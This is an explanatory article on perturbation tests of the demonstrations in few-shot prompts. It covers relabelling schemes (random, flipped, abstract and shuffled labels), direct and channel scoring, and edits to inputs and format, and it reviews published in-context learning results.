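# Perturbation tests for finding which parts of a prompt a language model relies on

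## What a perturbation test is and what it changes in a prompt

In a perturbation test, an experimenter changes one feature of the prompt given to a language model, holds the rest fixed and measures how the model's output changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call this method counterfactual prompting and mention audits of demographic bias and checks on a model's stated reasoning among its uses. Researchers also apply it to the solved examples that often precede a question in a prompt, to find out which parts of those examples the model relies on.

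### In-context learning

Solved examples help because of in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training has set). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the term in presenting GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. A small prompt for sorting film reviews looks like this:

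```
Review: The plot never slows down and the cast is superb.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of my life that I will not get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect ending.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The jokes are stale and the lead actor looks bored.
Sentiment:
```

Each of the first three reviews, together with its label, is a *demonstration*, a solved example consisting of an input and its label or answer. The last review is the *query*, the input that the model must answer. The number of demonstrations is the *shot count*, k, so here k = 3. This is small compared with the 10 to 100 demonstrations that Brown and colleagues typically used, which was about as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. All three demonstrations have gold labels, meaning the correct labels from the dataset, and the query's gold label is "negative".

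Brown and colleagues used the word "learning" without taking a position on whether a model picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, adds that practitioners often use the term for cases where the model appears to be learning something new. With film reviews, the model may be recognising the task, because a model trained on a large part of the web has seen many reviews, often with star ratings.

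### How the prompt becomes a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To get a label, the experimenter compares the probabilities of only the answers the task allows. These answers form the label space C, which contains "positive" and "negative" in the running prompt.

Direct scoring picks the label that is most probable given the input. With demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) and a query x, the prediction is

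$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

So the experimenter compares the probabilities of "negative" and "positive" after the final "Sentiment:". If the model gave them 0.55 and 0.30, with the rest spread over words that aren't labels, the prediction would be "negative".

Channel scoring turns the question round and picks the label under which the input is most probable. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, derive it from Bayes' rule:

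$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

The query is the same whichever label is under consideration, so P(x) cannot affect the choice. If every label is also equally likely beforehand, P(y) drops out too, and only P(x | y) is left to compare. With demonstrations in the prompt, each label now standing before its input, this becomes

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(x \mid y_1, x_1, \ldots, y_k, x_k, y)$$

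For the running prompt, the experimenter would put each example's label above its review, such as "Sentiment: positive" above the review of the superb cast. They would then measure the probability of the whole sentence about stale jokes after "Sentiment: negative" and again after "Sentiment: positive". Both probabilities will be tiny, since each is a product over all the tokens in the sentence, but the experimenter only needs to know which is larger.

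Anyone running a perturbation test has to say which of the two scores it uses. Under direct scoring the model predicts the label, while under channel scoring the label is part of the model's input, so editing the labels affects the prediction differently. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so Brown and colleagues compared the likelihood per token on most of their multiple-choice tasks. Neither score suits tasks with free-form answers. For mathematical word problems, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, let the model write out an answer and count it as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

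### Three prompts, one set of queries

The test compares three conditions: the original prompt, a perturbed prompt in which one feature of the demonstrations has changed, and a zero-shot baseline with no demonstrations (k = 0). All three must use the same queries, because otherwise a difference in score could come from one set of queries being easier than another.

Write D for the original demonstrations, D̃ for the perturbed ones and A for accuracy over the queries. Two differences then matter:

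$$A(D) - A(\tilde{D}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(\tilde{D}) - A(\varnothing)$$

The left-hand difference is the accuracy lost to the perturbation, and the right-hand one is what the demonstrations still contribute after it. In an invented example, accuracy is 90% with the original prompt and 85% with the perturbed one. If the zero-shot score is 60%, the damaged demonstrations still supply 25 of the 30 points that the intact ones supplied. If the zero-shot score is 84%, they supply only one of the original six points. Telling these two cases apart requires the zero-shot baseline.

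Zero-shot prompts differ between papers. Brown and colleagues removed the demonstrations but kept a plain-language instruction. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave the model only the input and compared P(y | x) across the labels. The last two lines of the running prompt don't name the permitted answers, so if they are the whole zero-shot prompt, any gain from adding demonstrations includes the gain from showing the model the words "positive" and "negative". An instruction that names both words would give the baseline that information too. Because this choice affects the measured gain, a careful write-up includes the full zero-shot prompt.

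Everything except the chosen feature should stay the same. For example, when Qiu and colleagues rewrite the inputs of demonstrations, they keep the instruction, the label names, the order of the demonstrations and the query unchanged. The number of demonstrations should also stay the same, unless that is what is being tested. Perfect isolation is impossible because even a one-word edit changes some wording besides the intended feature, and this side effect can confound the results.

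### What a demonstration carries

An experimenter can alter several features of a demonstration, such as a review with a label, more or less separately. Min and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, distinguish four: the pairing of inputs with labels, the distribution the inputs come from, the label space and the format. Order is a fifth, and *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) states that in-context learning is sensitive to it, as well as to the format and selection of demonstrations. Some demonstrations also contain worked reasoning. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes these as a question, intermediate reasoning steps and an answer.

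| Feature | What it is | One perturbation of the running prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Input-label pairing | Which label stands with which input | "Positive" and "negative" swap places, so the labels read negative, positive, negative |
| Input distribution | The kind of text the inputs come from | Sentences from elsewhere replace the reviews, for instance "The ferry leaves the island at six." |
| Label space | The set of answers the task allows, as the labels display it | Unrelated words replace the labels: lamp, river, river |
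| Format | The layout: field names, separators, an input followed by its label | Each demonstration becomes a single line, such as "A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. => positive" |
| Order | The sequence of the demonstrations | The "two hours of my life" demonstration moves to third place, next to the query |
| Worked reasoning | Steps between the input and the label | The reasoning from one demonstration moves to another |

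The running prompt has no worked reasoning, so to illustrate the last row, suppose each demonstration had a line of reasoning between the review and the label, and the first one read "Reasoning: The reviewer praises the pace and the acting." The perturbation would replace that line with the one from the second demonstration, "Reasoning: The reviewer regrets the time spent.", and leave the review and the label "positive" unchanged.

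The swap in the first row is an example of flipped labels, which follow a consistent rule. Random labels change the same feature less systematically, because they are drawn from the label space without regard to the inputs.

Min and colleagues use "format" narrowly, to mean only that inputs and labels come in pairs. They remove it by listing the inputs without labels or the labels without inputs. In a wider sense, format also includes line breaks, arrows and field names like "Review:". An experimenter who changes these would normally reformat the query as well, since leaving it in the old layout would add a mismatch between the query and the demonstrations.

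Several of these edits disturb more than the feature in their own row. Replacing the reviews with unrelated sentences also removes the correct pairing of inputs and labels, because a sentence about a ferry timetable has no sentiment and therefore no correct label. Replacing the labels with "lamp" and "river" removes the pairing as well as the label space, because the words are assigned to the reviews at random. Min and colleagues' design allows for this. Their prompts with sentences from a news corpus have random labels, so the natural comparison is with a prompt that has real task inputs and random labels, which differs only in the input text. Comparing them with the gold-label prompt would change both the input text and the pairing.

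Qiu and colleagues avoid this difficulty differently. They edit each input, which changes its style, and then relabel it so that the demonstration stays correct. In the running prompt, their procedure might change the first review to "I can't say that the plot moves or that the cast is superb" and its label to "negative".

### Containing information, depending on it and needing it

Someone reporting the results of a test of the labels in the running prompt might claim that the prompt contains information about which reviews count as positive, that the model's output depends on that information, or that the model could not have succeeded without it. These claims are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

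Reading a prompt shows what information it contains, but not whether a particular model used that information. The demonstrations pair praise with "positive" and complaint with "negative" whether or not a model ever receives them. Similarly, in work on tracing answers to sources, *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative based on its content, and notes that the same sources would still corroborate the answer if a different model had produced it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argue the same for information inside a model. A researcher may be able to extract a word's part of speech from the model's internal representation, but this is no evidence that the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues test for use by removing the property and observing what happens to the predictions.

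Dependence is causal, meaning that a model relies on a feature, for a stated set of queries, if changing that feature alone would change its output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to documents in a prompt. If a passage led to a response, removing the passage should substantially affect the response. The paper also distinguishes dependence from support. A passage may support a response that the model produced entirely from what it learned in pre-training. Or the model may misread a passage and assert something false, in which case the passage caused the statement without supporting it.

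The phrase "for a stated set of queries" is needed because a model may rely on the demonstrations for some queries and not others. It might label the review about stale jokes negative whatever the demonstrations look like, but rely heavily on them when labeling "Well, that was certainly a film."

*Need* is a stronger claim still. Suppose a model answers "positive" to the query about stale jokes when the demonstrations have flipped labels, and "negative" when there are no demonstrations. Its output depends on the pairing, because flipping the pairing changed the answer, but it doesn't need the pairing, because it answered correctly from the review alone. An experimenter who ran only the flipped prompt could easily mistake being misled by wrong labels for needing correct ones.

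*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) applies two terms from the study of causation, sufficiency and necessity, to demonstrations. A demonstration is sufficient if adding it is enough for the model to answer correctly, and necessary if the model no longer answers correctly once it is removed. Necessity here is relative to one model and one surrounding prompt, and the test does not show whether a different kind of help, such as a plain instruction, would also have worked.

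*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) requires a task that the model does well on and that can be solved only with the property in question. Ordinary sentiment labels fail this condition because a model can choose them using its knowledge of English. Abstract labels, which are arbitrary symbols that consistently replace the meaningful words, come much closer to meeting it. In the running prompt, the experimenter can replace every "positive" with "foo" and every "negative" with "bar", and accept only those two answers. Nothing in a model's training ties stale jokes to "bar", so a model that is right well over half the time, across many balanced queries and new assignments of the symbols, must be getting the link from the demonstrations.

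Which claim an evaluator cares about depends on the decision they face. Someone who pays annotators to label demonstrations wants to know about dependence. Where it holds, Min and colleagues' finding that random labels reduce accuracy only slightly would be a reason to spend the money on something else. An auditor who checks whether a patient's gender affects a diagnosis also wants to know about dependence, and it hardly matters whether the model needed to know the gender. A firm that wants a model to sort letters by the firm's own private codes instead needs to know that the model can learn the pairing from the prompt, because it cannot have seen those codes in training. Someone who has supplied a document and wants to know whether the answer came from it learns very little from finding the answer's words there.

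## Relabelling the demonstrations

Labels are the easiest part of a demonstration to change, because an experimenter can replace them without changing the inputs, the layout or the query. Researchers relabel demonstrations in several ways, and a model that still performs well under one may fail under another.

### What each kind removes and leaves

The table applies five kinds of relabelling to the running prompt, whose gold labels are positive, negative, positive.

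| Relabelling | New labels | What it removes | What it leaves | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | negative, negative, positive | Any systematic link between inputs and labels | Label space, inputs, format | "positive", "negative" |
| Partly correct labels | positive, positive, positive | Some of the correct pairs | A weaker link, label space, inputs, format | "positive", "negative" |
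| Flipped labels | negative, positive, negative | The match between a label's usual meaning and its use in the prompt | A consistent but reversed link, label space, inputs, format | "positive", "negative" |
| Abstract labels | foo, bar, foo | The meaning of the label words | A consistent link, inputs, format | "foo", "bar" |
| Random English words | lamp, river, river | The link and the label space | Inputs, format | "positive", "negative" |

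Only abstract labels follow a rule that a model can work out from the prompt, although random English words look similar. When the labels are random English words, the experimenter still compares "positive" with "negative", even though neither word appears in the prompt any longer.

When researchers flip the labels in the demonstrations, they usually still score the model's answers against the query's original gold label. A model that applies the reversed rule therefore scores badly, while a model that ignores how inputs are paired with labels scores as well as before.

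### How much a random label still tells

Random labels are often right. In a two-class task with k = 16, each one has an even chance of matching the gold label, so on average 8 of the 16 demonstrations stay correct. The number X of correct labels varies from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of 2, and the chance of 11 or more is

$$P(X \ge 11) = \frac{1}{2^{16}} \sum_{i=11}^{16} \binom{16}{i} = \frac{6885}{65536} \approx 0.105$$

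or about one draw in ten. In such a draw at least 69% of the labels are right, and the prompt still favours the correct rule. Draws with 5 or fewer correct labels are equally common and favour the reversed rule. Someone who draws labels once for each of five sets of demonstrations has a 43% chance that at least one set keeps 11 or more correct labels. With more classes fewer labels survive, on average k divided by the number of classes, which is about 5 of 16 in a three-class task.

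Fixing the number of correct labels removes this variation. For a condition with a% correct labels, Min and colleagues keep the gold labels of k × a/100 randomly chosen demonstrations and give each of the others an incorrect label. An experimenter can also use this method to plot the score against the share of correct labels.

That share does not measure how much information the labels carry. With two classes, a wrong label can only be the opposite one, so at 0% correct every positive review has the label "negative" and every negative review has the label "positive". These are flipped labels, and anyone who noticed the reversal could recover all the gold labels from them. If the two classes are equally common and a proportion a of the labels in each class is correct, one label carries

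$$I(a) = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits of information about the gold label. This comes to 1 bit at a = 1 and again at a = 0, about 0.19 bits at both 0.75 and 0.25, and nothing at 0.5. The least informative condition in a two-class task is therefore 50% correct.

If accuracy stays at 90% when all the labels are wrong, the model is ignoring the pairing of inputs and labels. If it falls to about 50%, the wrong labels have disrupted the model's answers without giving it a new rule. If it falls to 10%, the model has adopted the reversed rule.

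In a three-class task, Min and colleagues' procedure picks each wrong label from the two incorrect classes, so when 0% of the labels are correct, each one only rules out one class. To reverse the labels completely, an experimenter has to change them all along a fixed cycle, such as positive to neutral, neutral to negative and negative to positive.

### Small losses on average

Min and colleagues tested random labels on six models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3. They scored each model by both the direct and the channel method on 26 datasets (16 for classification and 10 with multiple-choice questions), using k = 16 demonstrations. For classification they reported macro-F1, which scores each class separately and then averages the scores, so that a common class can't dominate the result.

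Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points for nearly all combinations of model and scoring method. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The drop was smallest, at 0.1 to 0.9 points, for MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large further trained on many tasks presented as demonstrations.

The results with wholly wrong labels are stronger evidence. On a subset of nine datasets, MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. Three of the five classification datasets have only two classes, so the wrong labels in those were consistently swapped. A model that had learned the pairing of inputs and labels from the prompt would have scored below chance on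 them. MetaICL's performance hardly changed, which is difficult to explain unless it made very little use of the pairing.

Some of the other small losses are less informative because the scores had little room to fall. Under direct scoring, GPT-2, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model called fairseq did not do significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with gold labels. GPT-3 and the largest fairseq model also ran on only six datasets, with three sets of demonstrations each instead of five.

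Min and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned how inputs correspond to labels from training on ordinary text, and that the demonstrations helped them use this knowledge. They expect in-context learning to fail on tasks where the model has not already learned the correspondence. Random labels can't test that prediction, because they are still words such as "positive" that the model can interpret.

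Replacing the labels with random English words removes the label words from the demonstrations. Direct models scored 5 to 16 points lower with random English words than with random labels from the task's own label space. Channel models lost 0 to 2 points and sometimes gained. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because a direct model has to produce the label, so it helps if the prompt shows which labels are possible. In the running prompt, a direct model given only "lamp" and "river" after "Sentiment:" must still assign a higher probability to "negative" than to "positive". A channel model doesn't have to produce the label, because the label is already in its input. MetaICL and GPT-J were tested with both scoring methods, so the difference does not come from comparing different models. An experimenter who used only channel scoring would have concluded that the label words hardly matter.

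### Large losses on single datasets

An average over many datasets can hide large effects on a few of them. Min and colleagues report that random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) bases its main objection to their conclusion on this problem with averages. Its experiments cover 17 classification datasets with k = 16, mostly under direct scoring and with accuracy as the measure. It also introduces two measures of the size of such effects.

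Its best-known result is that GPT-J scored up to 80 points higher on a hate-speech dataset with correct labels than with wholly incorrect ones. The averages over five runs in its full results are 80.5% and 14.0%, a gap of 66.5 points. The table below gives those averages along with results on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and on the financial sentences. GPT-NeoX is an open model with 20 billion parameters. To get shuffled labels, the experimenter redistributes the gold labels at random among the 16 demonstrations, which breaks the pairing but keeps each label as frequent as before.

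| Model and dataset (accuracy, %) | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Shuffled labels | Random labels | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, hate speech | 89.5 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-J, SST-2 | 75.5 | 90.3 | 64.0 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, SST-2 | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J, financial sentences | 29.6 | 71.0 | 44.8 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-NeoX, financial sentences | 21.9 | 80.2 | 57.6 | 33.6 | 25.0 |

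The hate-speech result is weak evidence that GPT-J learned the pairing. Almost nine in ten texts in that dataset have the same label, so a model that always gives that label is 89.5% accurate, more than GPT-J was with correct demonstrations. GPT-J's macro-F1 with correct labels was 47.9, compared with 47.2 for always giving the common label. Making every label wrong also removes the common label from most of the demonstrations, so a model that simply repeats the most frequent label in them would fail in the same way. Shuffling the labels supports this explanation, because it breaks the pairing but keeps the label frequencies, and GPT-J's accuracy did not fall.

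SST-2 provides a better objection to Min and colleagues, because its two classes are about equally common. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 37 points, to well below its score without any demonstrations. When all the labels were wrong, GPT-J did not learn the reversed rule. Its accuracy of 49.4% and macro-F1 of 33.7 are about what a model gets by giving every review the same label, so the wrong labels seem to have pushed it towards one fixed answer. Random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's score by only 3 points on the same dataset, so the loss can differ greatly between models even with the same task, shot count and scoring method.

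Both effects appear on the financial sentences. GPT-J lost about 51 points with random labels but 26 with shuffled ones, and GPT-NeoX lost 47 and 23. Getting the label frequencies right therefore removed roughly half of the loss from random labels. This estimate is imprecise because the standard deviation across runs was 18 points for GPT-J with shuffled labels. Min and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind when they drew random labels in proportion to their true frequencies, which reduced GPT-J's loss under channel scoring from 5.0 to 3.5 points.

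Anyone who tests random labels on an unbalanced dataset should therefore also test shuffled labels. Another option is to balance the demonstrations. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* tried this on its unbalanced datasets, and wrong labels still reduced performance considerably, though less than before.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Random labels can show that a model manages without correct pairs, but not whether it could have learned from them. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two abilities that standard demonstrations call on together. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. If only recognition is at work, it makes no difference which label stands with which input:

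$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{k}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^{k}, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{k})$$

Pan and colleagues separate recognition from learning with three conditions. Gold labels allow both. Random labels are meant to allow only recognition, because there is no correct mapping to learn. Abstract labels, such as digits or letters, are meant to allow only learning, and the prompts in this condition also omit any wording that reveals the task. The team found that even the digit "0" was biased towards the negative class, so they randomly reassigned symbols to classes for every prompt to make such a bias help as often as it hurt.

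They ran the conditions on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance (by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3 model with 8 demonstrations), but accuracy barely changed with larger models or more demonstrations. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with gold ones, while the largest LLaMA model still did worse with abstract labels. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more steeply for sentiment than for natural language inference, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

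Differences in model size and number of demonstrations account for part of the disagreement over random labels. Min and colleagues worked mostly with 16 demonstrations and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues also found a small gap between gold and random labels in that range, but the gap widened with larger models and more demonstrations.

The conditions don't measure recognition and learning separately. Random labels don't stop a capable model from learning, because it may pick up accidental patterns from the wrong pairs. Performance that stays flat as models grow could therefore reflect both better recognition and greater harm from wrong labels. A model that handles abstract labels, meanwhile, may not be learning much. If it has recognised that the demonstrations are about sentiment, it only has to work out whether "foo" means positive or negative. Pan and colleagues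 accept that mapping the symbols back to known concepts could count as an advanced form of recognition.

A task with no familiar concept behind it gives a stricter test. Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, built one from lists of 16 random whole numbers. An undisclosed linear rule divided the lists into two classes, "foo" and "bar", and the prompt contained 16 lists from each. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. So a large model can partly learn a new mapping from the prompt, though far less reliably than it learns new names for positive and negative. For the firm that wants to sort letters by private codes, this means that codes that rename familiar categories are much easier for a model to pick up than codes that follow some rule of the firm's own.

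Wei, Lu and colleagues also replaced the natural labels with "foo" and "bar" on seven ordinary language tasks, using five families of models. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one inference dataset, Google's PaLM scored near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. On several easier tasks, including SST-2, even small models scored above chance.

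### Labels with more or less meaning

Labels can also fall between natural and abstract. Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025), in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, used a search procedure to find such labels. It starts with random words as class names for a sentiment task and swaps in other words as long as this makes the correct classes more probable on a small set of labelled sentences. A search on more sentences gives better names. For a task with three emotions, the search with Llama 70B found "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy" from 10 sentences, "panic", "rage" and "Cheers" from 40, and "fear", "angry" and "happy" from 70.

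Marinescu and colleagues then put these names into demonstrations for Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Without demonstrations, accuracy on the three-class task ranged from 33% (chance) to 87%, depending on the names. Accuracy generally rose as they added demonstrations, regardless of the names or model size, though it stayed flat for some of the worst names, mainly on a harder five-class task. Names that gave higher accuracy without demonstrations mostly still did so with them.

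This result qualifies Pan and colleagues' finding that small models gain nothing from more demonstrations with abstract labels, because the 1-billion-parameter model did gain, though more slowly. But the two papers used different tasks and models, and the 2025 experiment used one synthetic dataset of 1,000 sentences, so it does not show that small models learn new labels in general. The choice of replacement words can also shift accuracy by tens of points, as the experiment found, so a test that uses a single pair of abstract labels may largely measure the effect of that pair.

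To explain the pattern, Marinescu and colleagues propose that the probability of a label is proportional to a product of two terms:

$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{query}, \text{demonstrations}) \propto q(\text{label} \mid \text{query}, \text{demonstrations}) \times p(\text{label} \mid \text{query})$$

The factor q stands for what the model learns from the demonstrations, and p(label | query) for what it would predict without them. The factor q is assumed to depend very little on the choice of words.

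The same formula might apply to flipped labels, although Marinescu and colleagues did not test them. Suppose a model without demonstrations favours "negative" over "positive" by 9 to 1 for the review about stale jokes. A few flipped demonstrations might favour "positive" by 3 to 1. The combined odds would then be 3 to 1 for "negative", so the answer would still be correct, but its probability would drop from 0.90 to 0.75. More flipped demonstrations might favour "positive" by 20 to 1, which would change the answer. Accuracy could therefore hold steady at first and then fall quickly as k grows.

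### Which models follow flipped labels

Wei, Lu and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels on six two-class tasks. They used 16 demonstrations per class, so each prompt had 32, twice as many as Min and colleagues used, although both groups report k = 16.

With every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model followed the new rule most of the time. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Accuracy changed little for small models, and for the GPT-3 models, including the largest, it fell to about 50% but not clearly below. Wei, Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges as models get larger. Abstract labels were almost always easier for the models to follow than flipped ones, as one would expect, since the demonstrations don't have to compete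 with a familiar meaning.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, also affects the results. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size, but it did not fall below the guessing level with flipped labels at any size. Instruction tuning apparently strengthened the model's reliance on familiar label meanings more than its ability to learn new ones. Some instruction-tuned models still follow flipped labels, as text-davinci-002, from the InstructGPT family, did.

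*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* is another paper of that year with flipped labels.

In the paper's experiments, flipping the labels usually made both accuracy and log-likelihood significantly worse wherever the model did better than guessing when given the original labels.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, comes to the much firmer conclusion that small models cannot learn flipped labels at all. He tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to 8 demonstrations. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The rate counts answers that match both the gold label and the flipped label. Flipping always changes the label, so no answer can match both. Even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score zero, so the measure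 can't support his conclusion.

The accuracies in the same paper are informative, and they point to partial success. These are the results for five of the models on SST-2:

| Model (accuracy, %) | Gold, k = 8 | Flipped, k = 1 | Flipped, k = 2 | Flipped, k = 4 | Flipped, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
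| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

With 8 flipped demonstrations, the base version of Llama gave the flipped label for about 63% of the reviews. Its accuracy was still falling steeply, so more demonstrations might have produced a full reversal. The instruction-tuned version followed the flipped labels less often, as Flan-PaLM did compared with PaLM. Size alone does not explain the results, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma followed the flipped labels less often than both the smaller and the larger Gemma.

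Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review as POS or NEG, which the flipped demonstrations contradicted. A model that kept to the usual meanings of the labels was therefore obeying the instruction. Wei, Lu and colleagues used a plain layout of inputs and outputs without such an instruction. A test of whether a model can follow flipped labels should leave the instruction out, or be run both with and without it.

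A score below 50% does not prove that a model has followed the flipped labels, either. On a paraphrase dataset, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 34.8% with 8 flipped demonstrations, but only 42.9% with correct ones, so the flipping did not cause most of its errors. Readers need the gold-label score from the same prompt to see this.

With more than two classes, the experimenter should also count how many answers match the flipped label, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model learned the new rule or the demonstrations only disrupted its performance. On a news task with four topics, Krishna Kumar moved each label one step along a cycle, and the accuracy of the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 85.6% to 43.9%. Only 20.8% of its answers matched the flipped label and 35% matched neither that label nor the gold one, so the demonstrations had disrupted the model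 more than they had taught it the new rule.

None of these experiments includes the largest models of 2026. The newest experiments, from 2025, tested models of up to 12 billion parameters with flipped labels and up to 70 billion with labels of varying meaning. Because the results depend so much on the model, its training and the number of demonstrations, they are a poor guide to how a current system would respond. To find out, an evaluator would need to run the relabelled prompts on that system.

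## Changing the inputs and the format

Replacing a review in the running prompt changes the topic, wording and style at once, and even a small layout change affects every demonstration and the query. It is therefore hard to tell which of several changes to the inputs or format changed the score.

### Unrelated text in place of the inputs

Min and colleagues replaced each demonstration input with a random sentence from CC-News, a collection of news pages, and paired it with one of the task's labels at random. They chose sentences about as long as the query to control for length. One of their demonstrations for the financial-news task pairs a description of a colour lithograph with the label "neutral".

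GPT-J with either scoring method and MetaICL with channel scoring scored 3 to 16 points lower on these prompts than on prompts with real inputs and random labels. MetaICL's score with direct scoring dropped very little. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J with direct scoring did significantly worse than it did without any demonstrations.

Min and colleagues suggest that inputs from the right distribution bring the task closer to ordinary language modelling, in which each passage continues text of the same kind. They also suspect that a model makes more use of the part of a demonstration that it has to generate. MetaICL's results fit this second idea well. Unrelated inputs lowered its performance under channel scoring, where the model predicts the input, but random English labels did not. The reverse was true under direct scoring. GPT-J's results fit less well, because unrelated inputs lowered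 its performance under direct scoring too.

How much this perturbation removes depends on the template. The usual template in these experiments has no field names for sentiment tasks, so only the labels still hint at the task. In the running prompt, however, the word "Review:" would still precede the sentence about the ferry. The test also doesn't show whether topic, vocabulary or style matters most. An experimenter could narrow this down with restaurant reviews, which keep the opinions and the style but change the subject.

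### The query as every input

The query itself certainly comes from the right distribution, so it might seem an ideal replacement for the other inputs. Min and colleagues tried this, pairing each copy of the query with a random label. The running prompt would become:

```
Review: The jokes are stale and the lead actor looks bored.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The jokes are stale and the lead actor looks bored.
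Sentiment: negative

Review: The jokes are stale and the lead actor looks bored.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The jokes are stale and the lead actor looks bored.
Sentiment:
```

Random labels had done little harm in Min and colleagues' other experiments, so this prompt should have worked about as well as real inputs with random labels. Instead, it did significantly worse than most other prompts with demonstrations. They think this happened because the repetition changes the format. A sentence repeated before every label looks like part of the separator, so the prompt resembles a bare list of labels with a long separator between them.

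Copying could also explain the low score. The random labels now follow the exact text of the query, so a model that copies whatever came after that text earlier would lean towards "positive", which appears twice. To separate copying from the effect of repetition, an experimenter could repeat one other review from the same dataset in every demonstration, so that the random labels are no longer attached to the query. Repetition would be the likely cause if the score stayed low, and copying if it recovered. Without that comparison, the low score is not evidence about the input distribution, the one feature the variant was supposed to preserve.

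### Edited inputs with correct labels

Qiu and colleagues tested edited inputs with updated labels, using hand-written pairs of sentences from AdvGLUE, a benchmark of inputs meant to cause language models to make mistakes. In one pair, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is labeled "positive". The edited version changes "can" to "can't" and is labeled "negative".

Each prompt contained 32 SST-2 demonstrations. The team replaced anywhere from none to all of them with edited versions, tested the model on unedited queries and averaged the accuracy over 100 random draws. Every demonstration and query included an instruction to do sentiment analysis and answer only "positive" or "negative", so the task was hard to mistake. The last column of the table comes from a control condition described below.

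| Model (accuracy, %) | No demonstrations | 0% edited | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
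| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

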